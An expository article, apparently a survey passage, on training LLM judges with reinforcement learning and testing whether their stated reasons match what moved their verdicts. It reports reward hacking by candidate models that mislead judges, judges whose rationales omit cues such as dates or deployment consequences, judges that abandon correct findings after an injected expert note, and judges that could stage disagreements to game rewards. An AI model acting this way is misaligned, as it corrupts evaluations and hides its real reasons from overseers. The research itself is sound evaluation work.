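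In the basic version, every token in a sample gets the same advantage, so training reinforces sample 3's invented claim about the history books just as strongly as the correct addition in sample 1.

The method needs a gold label for every pair, which is easy to get for maths and hard to get for chat. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made their own labels. For 5,000 maths problems, they labelled an answer with a wrong result as the worse one. For 17,000 chat requests, they had a model alter each request and answer the altered version, then labelled that answer as the worse response to the original. This makes verdicts checkable for any prompt without human graders, but an answer to a slightly different request may be easier to reject than the weaker of two real attempts at the original.

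### What five projects reward

JudgeLRM, Think-J, J1, TIR-Judge and JudgePanel all reward the judge for a correct verdict. They differ in what else they reward, and the judge can learn from each additional reward or exploit it.

JudgeLRM scores both answers from 1 to 10, and its reward has four parts. A well-formed output adds 1 point. Ranking the answers correctly adds 2, while ranking them wrongly subtracts 1.5. Matching both labelled scores exactly adds 1, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2. A correct ranking adds another 0.2 if the gap between the scores is at least as large as in the labels, which Chen and colleagues treat as confidence. If the labels are 8 and 5 and the judge gives 9 and 5, the reward is 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 out of a possible 4.2.

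The last term never penalises too wide a gap, which *Think-J* suggests can be a problem. With a reward based on the gap between two scores, its judge pushed scores towards the extremes, and the Llama judge's accuracy was 81.3% instead of 84.1%. The final reward instead uses a three-point scale for how much better the preferred answer is, along with 1 point for a right verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one. The printed formula adds the size of the error in this strength rating, which would reward mistakes, so anyone reusing it should check the sign. The strength term helped the 32-billion-parameter judge by only a point and hurt the smaller Llama judge. The format penalty had a much larger effect, and removing it lowered the larger judge's RewardBench score from 90.5% to 79.4%.

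J1's basic reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its training data includes every pair of answers in both orders, and one variant gives the reward only if the verdict is right both times. This made the 8-billion-parameter judge more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad. On PPE Correctness, a large set of answers to maths, science, coding and other questions with checkable solutions, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

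Whitehouse and colleagues got a larger improvement by training a version of J1 to score one answer at a time, rewarding it when the better answer of a pair got the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect this judge, but it can give both the same score. It ranked 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly and tied 9.4%. For a developer mainly worried about position bias, this is a better result than any of the consistency rewards achieved at this model size.

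In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to write and run Python code while judging. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 0.1 for a correct one, rising to 1 if the output is also well formed and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. On safety and general chat questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it doesn't run code.

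One example shows why TIR-Judge uses code. The prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, containing the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3 8B, judging without code, counted 23 Os in answer A and 20 in answer B, then wrote that B had more and chose B. TIR-Judge ran a short program that counted 58 in A and 60 in B and found lower-case letters in B, so it chose A.

Without this training, the tool barely helped the judge. Untrained Qwen3 8B scored 65.5% on PPE Correctness without code and 65.7% with it, and did worse with code on a test of instruction-following. Training raised its score on PPE Correctness to 75.7%. Compared with a text-only judge trained on the same data, the judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on chat and safety.

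JudgePanel goes furthest in rewarding the process as well as the result. A wrong final verdict earns a reward of 0.7 if most speakers had the right answer just before the end, 0.5 if most had it at the start, and 0.3 if at least one did. Separate rewards cover the quality of the discussion, whether it was worth having, and the format. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever reward is furthest from its target.

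The discussion reward shows how hard it is to score good deliberation. A discussion earns the full point if a speaker changes position and the final verdict is right. If nobody changes position, it earns 0.3, even when the verdict is right. The published version of the shirt discussion, an example of good deliberation, would earn 0.3 because no speaker changes verdict. A judge could score higher by deliberately writing a mistaken first opinion and then correcting it. Qian and colleagues report that 91% of changes of position on RewardBench were constructive, well above the 50% they would expect by chance, but a judge that had learned to stage its disagreements would also score well on that measure.

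### How much training helped

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. TIR-Judge appears in the version trained without a stronger model's rationales.

| Judge | Trained from | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.8 → 76.3 | 65.7 → 66.5 |
| J1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 85.7 | 54.0 → 73.4 |
| J1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 → 93.3 | 69.5 → 82.7 |
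| Think-J 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.5 → 90.5 | 68.3 → 79.8 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | Qwen3 8B | 87.0 → 89.1 | 77.9 → 83.7 |
| JudgePanel 14B | Qwen3 14B | 86.2 → 91.3 | 72.3 → 87.5 |

Each project tested its own judge in its own way, except for JudgeLRM, whose figures come from Qian and colleagues. The change within a row therefore means more than the ranking between rows. JudgeLRM is the only judge that got worse on RewardBench.

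Chen and colleagues' own results for JudgeLRM are much better. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons labelled by people, the 7B judge trained with reinforcement learning agreed with 78.3% of the labels, compared with 64.0% for its starting model and 73.6% for a version fine-tuned on the same data. The training labels came from GPT-4, and on a test set also labelled by GPT-4, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by less than two points. Its advantage was therefore larger on the human labels, which is encouraging. But the improvement on PandaLM didn't carry over to RewardBench, even though both ask the judge to pick the better of two answers. Developers who download a trained judge should compare it with its untrained starting model on their own cases.

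The share of the gain that comes from reinforcement learning also varies. After training to copy panel discussions, JudgePanel scored 89.5% on RewardBench and 83.8% on RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning supplied only about a third of its total gain on the first benchmark and about a quarter on the second. When the researchers removed any one of the rewards for discussion, efficiency or format, the judge ended up scoring slightly lower on RewardBench than it had before reinforcement learning.

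TIR-Judge, by contrast, scored higher on PPE Correctness when trained without a teacher model. Xu and colleagues trained one version on about 10,000 worked judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning. Another version, with no teacher, alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful judgements. At 4 billion parameters, the version without a teacher scored 76.3% and the version with one scored 71.3%. At 8 billion, the scores were 75.7% and 73.0%.

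Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge better. When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, JudgeLRM's agreement with people stayed at 78.3%, and its F1 score, which gives more weight to the rarer verdicts, fell from 75.1 to 71.3. J1's comparisons settled at around 500 tokens without any reward for length.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Chen and colleagues write that their reward promotes "faithful reasoning", but no part of it depends on what the reasoning contains. The program checks that the reasoning sits between the right markers and then checks the scores. The rewards in J1, Think-J and TIR-Judge don't depend on the content of the reasoning either, except that TIR-Judge checks that the code runs. In the bookshop example, all of them would reward sample 3 for choosing A, although its only stated reason is false.

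Rewarding correct verdicts favours sound reasoning to some extent, because a judge that usually invents its reasons will often be wrong. The effect is strongest when the judge can't guess the answer without working it out. It is much weaker when the judge chooses between two chat answers, because a random guess is right half the time and picking the longer answer may be right more often.

One version of Think-J trains the judge on rationales from a second model, called a critic, which is given a verdict and writes a rationale for it. When the judge gets a pair wrong, the critic writes a rationale for the right verdict, and the judge is trained to prefer that rationale to its own. With Llama 3 8B, the resulting judge scored 83.2% on RewardBench, close to the 84.1% from GRPO. But the critic writes its rationale to justify a verdict already chosen, and a judge's explanations are hard to trust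 when they are produced the same way.

In 2026, several projects began to reward the rationale itself. *R-Align* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model, the meta-judge, finds that the rationale agrees with a reference judgement. If the reference for the bookshop pair relies on the correct total, sample 3 now earns 0, so the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training discourages the invented claim.

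*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the meta-judge's yes or no with a graded score. The judge lists its reasons, and the score measures how well the list matches the reasons people gave, with more credit for putting the matching ones first. The score is the list's average precision. At each matching reason, this measure takes the share of reasons up to that point that match, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose people gave two reasons, and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is 0.83. If the second and third match instead, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the score drops to 0.58. The reward is this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

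Both methods need reference reasons, which are expensive to collect. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them. When several samples reach the same correct verdict, the method assesses whether each rationale is valid and supports the verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the better-justified sample. The judge can therefore learn from groups in which every verdict is correct, which give ordinary GRPO no training signal. The paper reports that the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by up to 14.8 points.

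These rewards should reduce the number of rationales that contain false claims or don't fit the verdict, but they don't establish that the stated reasons produced the verdict. A judge could learn to list the reasons people usually give while still choosing the longer answer, and it would be rewarded whenever the longer answer was better. The judge also learns the meta-judge's mistakes.

### Using a reasoning judge to train other models

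Benchmark accuracy measures how well a judge evaluates answers that already exist. But when the judge supplies rewards, training shifts the candidate model's answers toward whatever scores higher, including answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reports a controlled test of this.

They chose one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge, and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as correct. Using about 164,000 scored answers, they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 4 or 8 billion in the main comparison, first copied the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through GRPO, with this reward:

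*r* = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81

Here *ŝ* is the judge's score, *s* is the gold judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A score that is off by three still earns 0.89, while an invalid score gets −1. This second stage mainly fixed the output format, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three candidates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the candidates' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

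With non-reasoning judges, the training judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the gold judge's rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the candidate learns what raises the reward instead of what the reward is meant to measure. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

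Agreement scores would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. When the researchers gave the 14B judge rubrics written by the gold judge, its score rose to 89.7, above the 8B reasoning judge's 89.3, but the candidates trained with it still hacked the reward.

The benefit of reasoning judges depended on access to the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges with GRPO alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, agreement fell only slightly, from 85.9 to 85.1, but candidates trained with these judges hacked the reward much as they had with non-reasoning judges. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained to copy short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to worse hacking than those trained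 to copy about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

However, when the researchers read the outputs, they found that candidates trained with reasoning judges had earned their high scores with text that misled the judges rather than with good answers. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The same kind of output also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. As the judge on a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

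The study's design helps explain how candidates could score better while giving worse answers. The reasoning judges learned to reason from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which also scored the candidates. A small judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably overlooks many of the same flaws, so a candidate that learns to mislead one also learns to mislead the other. The experiment shows that copying the gold judge's reasoning produces candidates that the gold judge rates highly, but it can't show that those candidates, or the judges that trained them, are better by any independent standard.

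This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found a teacher's reasoning essential, while Xu and colleagues found that TIR-Judge did as well or better without it. TIR-Judge's teacher did not write the benchmark labels, many of which come from answer keys and executed tests, so imitating the teacher could help the judge only by making it more accurate. The two studies also measured different things, since Xu and colleagues did not use their judge as a reward over a long training run.

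A developer who uses a reasoning judge as a reward therefore needs a second source of scores that played no part in training the judge, preferably people or executable tests, and has to read a sample of outputs throughout the run. In this study, the most dramatic change came after step 700, so a check at step 500 would have missed it. Running the judge also takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each candidate and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. When they had the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately, training took roughly six times as long.

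## Testing whether the stated reasons moved the verdict

To test whether a rationale omits something that moved the verdict, a developer can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a line about who wrote each answer. The developer then checks whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions that line.

### The cue-swap test

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue. Below the answers, the developer adds invented dates, 2025 for Response 1 and 1950 for Response 2. The developer records the verdict and the rationale, swaps the dates, and runs the judge again. The question, the answers and their order stay the same, so only the dates or chance can explain a different verdict.

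The dates are a cue, meaning information that shouldn't affect the verdict. Other cues give the author's age or education, or even name the judge itself as the author of one answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) defines two measures for the test:

*verdict shift rate* = (pairs whose verdict changes after the swap) / (all pairs)

*cue acknowledgment rate* = (rationales that give the cue as a reason) / (all rationales)

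Here is an invented result for 100 pairs. The rows show the judge's choice when Response 1 has the new date, and the columns show its choice after the swap.

| | Then picks Response 1 (now old) | Then picks Response 2 (now new) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks Response 1 (new) | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| First picks Response 2 (old) | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The verdict changes in 30 pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 30%. In 26 of those pairs the judge follows the new date, and in 4 it follows the old one. The two runs produce 200 rationales. If 10 of them give the date as a reason, the cue acknowledgment rate is 5%.

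Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance, since judges can change their verdicts between identical runs even at temperature zero. The developer can estimate how many by running the same prompts twice without swapping anything. If 8 verdicts in 100 change in that test, the dates probably account for about 22 of the 30.

A judge passes this test if its verdicts stay the same, or if they change and its rationales include the reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal and Kumar, 2026) uses a stricter standard, cue invariance, which requires both the rankings and the explanations to stay stable. It also tests a protocol that makes the judge commit to its evidence before scoring.

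### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the swap on six judges from older model generations. They used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' answers to factual questions, and 100 from LitBench, a set of short creative pieces. The labels were about the answer's source, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

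The dates had a large effect. In the table, the shift is how many percentage points more often the judge chose Response 1 when that response had the new date than when it had the old one. The other columns give the cue acknowledgment rate as a percentage.

| Judge | ELI5 shift | ELI5 acknowledgment | LitBench shift | LitBench acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
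| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on LitBench and never mentioned the date.

Education labels had even larger effects in some cases. On LitBench, Qwen3 235B favoured the author labelled as educated by 74 points and mentioned education in 13% of its rationales, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured that author by 65 points and mentioned education in 1.5%. Judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as human to answers labelled as the work of a language model, and almost never gave the label as a reason. Gemma 3 27B preferred the human label by 45 points on LitBench. On ELI5, GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as human to answers from an unknown source by 7 points, and by 18 points when the label called the author an expert.

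Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small shifts with no consistent direction. No judge ever mentioned gender.

Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B often mentioned dates and education when they judged factual answers, but seldom when they judged stories. This may be because a date can be relevant to a factual answer. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check every claim might reasonably take that into account. It is much harder to argue that a story is worse because it is old. A cue's relevance determines whether the judge was right to use it, but a faithful rationale would mention any cue the judge used, relevant or not.

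### How much a missing mention proves

The six judges in this study had to return the number of the chosen response, followed by a brief reason. None wrote out long reasoning first, so the results concern short explanations written after the verdict and provide little evidence about judges that reason before deciding.

The prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asked why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced the choice. A judge that cites only correctness and clarity is following the instructions, even if the date affected its verdict. The omission still misleads the reader, but the question may partly explain it.

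Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report the net difference in how often the judge chose Response 1. In the invented example, the share is 30% and the net difference is 62 − 40 = 22 points. If 15 verdicts had moved towards the new date and 15 towards the old one, the share would still be 30%, but the net difference would be zero. The small gender figures therefore show that the judges had no overall preference for men or women, but gender labels may still have changed individual verdicts.

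One advantage of the net difference is that random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. A developer should report both figures. Samples of 100 pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval around the 22-point shift runs from about 12 to 32. GPT-4o's 6-point preference for human over machine labels on ELI5 could be chance, but its 30-point preference for new answers almost certainly isn't.

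The acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that never changed. Qwen3 235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, although its net shift was only 3 points. Mentioning a label therefore doesn't prove that it affected the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly notes that a reference to a bias in a reasoning trace doesn't establish that the trace caused the answer. For Qwen3 235B and the dates, every changed verdict may have come with an honest mention, or the mentions may have been mostly in other cases. To find out, a developer would have to calculate the acknowledgment rate for the changed verdicts alone.

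This problem doesn't arise when the acknowledgment rate is zero. A net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts changed with the dates, yet none of its rationales mentioned the dates. Chance might explain a few of those changes, but not most. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o's short rationales left out something that moved its verdicts.

### When the reasoning comes first

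Most of the evidence on whether reasoning written first is more faithful comes from multiple-choice tests in which researchers add a hint pointing to one option and check whether the model follows it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted features such as a pattern in the position of the answers or an answer suggested by a supposed authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their step-by-step reasoning.

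In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so long reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

The Anthropic researchers also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A judge rewarded only for right verdicts could likewise learn to pick longer answers without learning to say so.

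Young then tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 90% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

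DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of influential hints in this study, almost double the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, he defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model may have changed since. Models acknowledged a hint about an illicitly obtained answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

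These rates depend heavily on how researchers detect an acknowledgment. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one method that combined keywords with a panel of models found acknowledgment in 97% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 54% of the same cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so a keyword search can count too many acknowledgments. Using a model as the detector helps, but the one in that paper agreed with human labels only 80% of the time. Anyone who measures a judge's acknowledgment rate should label a sample of rationales by hand.

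Researchers also disagree about what it means when a rationale doesn't mention the hint. The same paper argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. Suppose the 1950 label makes a judge look for outdated claims, and the judge bases its verdict on one it finds. A rationale that cites this claim gives a real cause of the verdict but leaves out why the judge looked for it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may bias the reasoning slightly at many points, in which case no single sentence would contain the effect. Rationales like these are incomplete rather than false, but they hide the label's influence from anyone relying on the verdict, and the judge might not have checked the other answer for outdated claims.

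### The trace and the visible answer

A reasoning model may acknowledge a hint in its trace but leave it out of its final answer. By keyword count, the 12 models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 88% of traces and 29% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the share of influenced cases with this kind of mismatch ranged from 20% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 95% for Step 3.5 Flash.

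Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognised. Some of it may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt asked the model to select one answer and a short reply leaves little room to acknowledge the cue. Either way, someone who reads only the final rationale can miss a cue that the trace mentions. Developers who can save the traces should do so, and should measure acknowledgment separately in the trace and the rationale.

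That isn't always possible, because some providers show only a summary of the trace, and a summary can easily leave out a passing remark about a label. Even the full trace may become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. The verdict half of the cue-swap test still works in these cases, because it uses only the judge's choices.

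### Tests on reasoning judges

Studies of reasoning judges have mostly tested whether reasoning protects the verdict from a cue. Jayarao and colleagues concluded that their small Qwen 3 judges were better at ignoring superficial features such as length when they thought first. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning gave less protection. When they falsely told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of human preferences fell from 73% to 37%.

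Reasoning seems to have made judges modestly more robust on preference data, although the researchers concluded that reasoning judges were no more robust than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same family, fell from 70% to 25% accuracy on that set. Across two such pairs of models and four preference sets, the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. However, GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length, lost less than any of them, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 was much steadier on factual questions, where its largest loss from the false majority was 10 points, in maths.

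The traces in this study did discuss the majority's opinion. Wang, Lou and colleagues describe judges that began with their own assessment, noticed that it conflicted with the majority, and gradually changed their criteria until they agreed with it. The resulting judgement still appeared independent. A reader could see the change in the whole trace, but the last paragraph alone would look like an ordinary argument for the wrong answer.

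In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether responses were safe. In some runs, they added a sentence saying what high or low scores would mean for the model being judged, such as retraining or wider deployment. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, marked 23% of one set of borderline responses unsafe when it read that high scores would lead to deployment, down from 33%. They report that none of the judge's 4,560 reasoning traces mentioned the consequences.

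That zero needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the search may have failed. The researchers searched the traces for a list of words that included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A judge assessing harmful requests would probably use at least one of the listed words occasionally, whatever it had read about its scores, but the search found none in thousands of traces. Their detailed results also cover only about 3,460 judgements by this model under the added sentences. The shift is uncertain too, because the 10-point fall was the largest on the two main safety benchmarks, and on the other one the same sentence made the judge mark slightly more borderline responses as unsafe.

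*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could run code, query databases and inspect files to check. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each task, then added a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion and took the majority of three more. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

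In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and passed the agent. With the note in its prompt, the judge also confirmed all 200 rows but failed the agent.

The researchers had three models compare each judge's runs with and without the note and classify each wrong reversal. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated much as it had without the note, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the note's verdict instead. The other two judges, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers and broke ties, so it helped classify its own mistakes.

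These reversals differ from GPT-4o's failure to mention dates. When a judge writes that all 200 rows are present and then fails the agent, the text shows that the verdict doesn't follow from the evidence. A developer can look for such contradictions by having someone read the findings without the verdict and say what the verdict should be. This won't catch a judge that invents evidence to fit the note.

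An expert's opinion is also a better reason to reconsider than a random label. When Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong, the note gave the right one, and Sonnet switched to it 30% of the time. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut wrong reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut corrections from 30% to 12%. For a developer who wants the judge's own assessment, the simplest protection is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

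### Testing the reasons a judge does give

A developer can use the cue-swap test to look for causes that the rationale omits, and can also check whether a reason in the rationale affected the verdict. If the rationale lists an answer's worked example as a strength, the developer can delete the example and run the judge again.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested whether a judge's stated reasons affected its scores for literary passages, mainly using DeepSeek R1 as the judge. The model's reasoning included praise for the passages' vocabulary, among other qualities. Moëll weakened one feature at a time in five well-known passages and had the model score each version out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for making the voice generic and 2.8 for simplifying the structure. Vocabulary apparently affected the score much less than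 the praise suggested.

Five passages is a very small sample, and simplifying a passage's vocabulary may change it less than simplifying its structure. An unchanged result is also ambiguous, because an answer may have several merits, each enough to win the comparison. Removing one then leaves the verdict unchanged even if the judge took it into account. The test is more informative when the judge gives scores, because a small drop is visible even if the preferred answer stays the same.

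Both tests require the developer to guess which feature to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the guessing. A language model proposes features that might affect a decision. The system then tests each feature and flags those that significantly change the outcome but that the tested model's reasoning doesn't cite as a reason. On hiring, loan and university admission decisions, the system found that seven models had unmentioned biases involving features such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing.

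The system needs only the models' inputs and outputs, so a developer could apply the same approach to a judge, with features such as headings, length or a confident tone. A search through dozens of features will flag some by chance, so the developer should retest each flagged feature on pairs not used in the search.

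## Making a judge's reasons checkable

A developer can make a judge's reasons easier to check by having the judge collect its evidence before scoring, so that a reader can compare each claim with the text it cites. The developer can also fit a simple statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts from features of the answers, without using the judge's own explanation.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

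In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple call their version of the first approach Proof-Before-Preference. With two summaries of one document, it works like this:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Every note must quote or point to a passage that supports it, and the judge may not name a winner yet.
2. The protocol locks the notes, so the judge can't edit them or add new evidence.
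3. Using only the notes, the judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points on each criterion.
4. The judge adds up the points, ranks the summaries or declares a tie, and writes one sentence of justification that refers to the notes.

Suppose a judge's note on accuracy quotes "opened in 1987" from the summary and "opened in 1978" from the document. A reader can check the discrepancy in seconds, and a program can confirm that both quotations appear in the texts. A rationale that only calls the summary "less precise" gives the reader nothing to look up. Genuine quotations can still be one-sided, for example when a date label leads the judge to look for outdated claims.

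The published prompt tells the judge to score only from its notes, but it also contains the document, both summaries and any labels naming their authors, so a label could still affect the scores directly. A developer could enforce the instruction by scoring in a separate call that contains only the notes. A label could then affect the verdict only by changing what the judge wrote in its notes, where a reader might notice it.

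### How it compared with two simpler prompts

The researchers tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. They ran each judge with three prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-guided prompt also named the four criteria. The third prompt was Proof-Before-Preference.

In most tests, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people each compared 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software that copies sentences from the document. They also swapped these labels, or replaced them with badges that carried no information. In another test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped,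 saw the corrected labels, and judged again. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone.

The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Result | Direct verdict | Criterion-guided | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after label correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
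| Shift towards confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Rationales echoing the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Rationales echoing the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The number of ties gives the clearest evidence for the lock. When the evidence was locked, no judge's ties changed by more than 14 in 1,000 pairs, whichever labels it saw. With criterion-guided prompts, the share of ties fell from 71–84% without labels to 8–22% with the supposedly correct labels.

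The criterion-guided judges were also the most easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. A completeness criterion could similarly give judges a reason to reward padding.

This doesn't mean that working through criteria makes a judge worse. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criterion-guided judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but their published prompt asks for a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation. If the judges used that prompt, they had four criteria for defending a choice but no chance to reason before making it. The prompt also only named qualities, whereas the rubrics that helped small Qwen 3 judges on safety questions defined what a good answer looked like.

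### Problems with the results

A judge that called every pair a tie would pass most of these tests. Ties were usually the right verdict here, but a developer also needs to know whether the locked judges can find the better answer when there is one. The judges preferred a language model's summaries to the older software's at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't state which prompt produced that result. Frequent ties also make it easier for verdicts to stay the same after a label correction, although Gemma tied most often and still changed 22% of its locked verdicts, more than any other judge.

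The direct judges' response to labels is hard to interpret. Without labels, they chose the first summary in 46 to 55% of pairs. With the supposedly correct labels, which presented the first summary as a language model's work, they chose it in 75 to 100%. When the labels were swapped, they still chose the first summary in 75 to 100% of pairs, although judges following the labels should have switched to the second. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time under both sets of labels.

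Tapwal and colleagues describe this as a lack of susceptibility to misleading labels in one place and as strong susceptibility in another. The counts better fit an order effect in which the presence of any labels made these judges favour whichever summary came first. But the researchers report randomising the order, which should have prevented this pattern, so they may also have applied or recorded the labels incorrectly.

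This also changes the meaning of the 76 to 85% figure. Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both with swapped labels and with correct ones, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when it saw the labels corrected. It must have switched away from the summary that the corrected labels favoured. The judge may have treated the correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. The test would then measure how easily a judge changes its verdict when someone revisits it, rather than whether it prefers a label.

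One measure of the rationales is even less reliable. To see how much a judge rewrote its explanation when the verdict stayed the same, the researchers converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the vectors:

*drift* = (1 − cos) / 2

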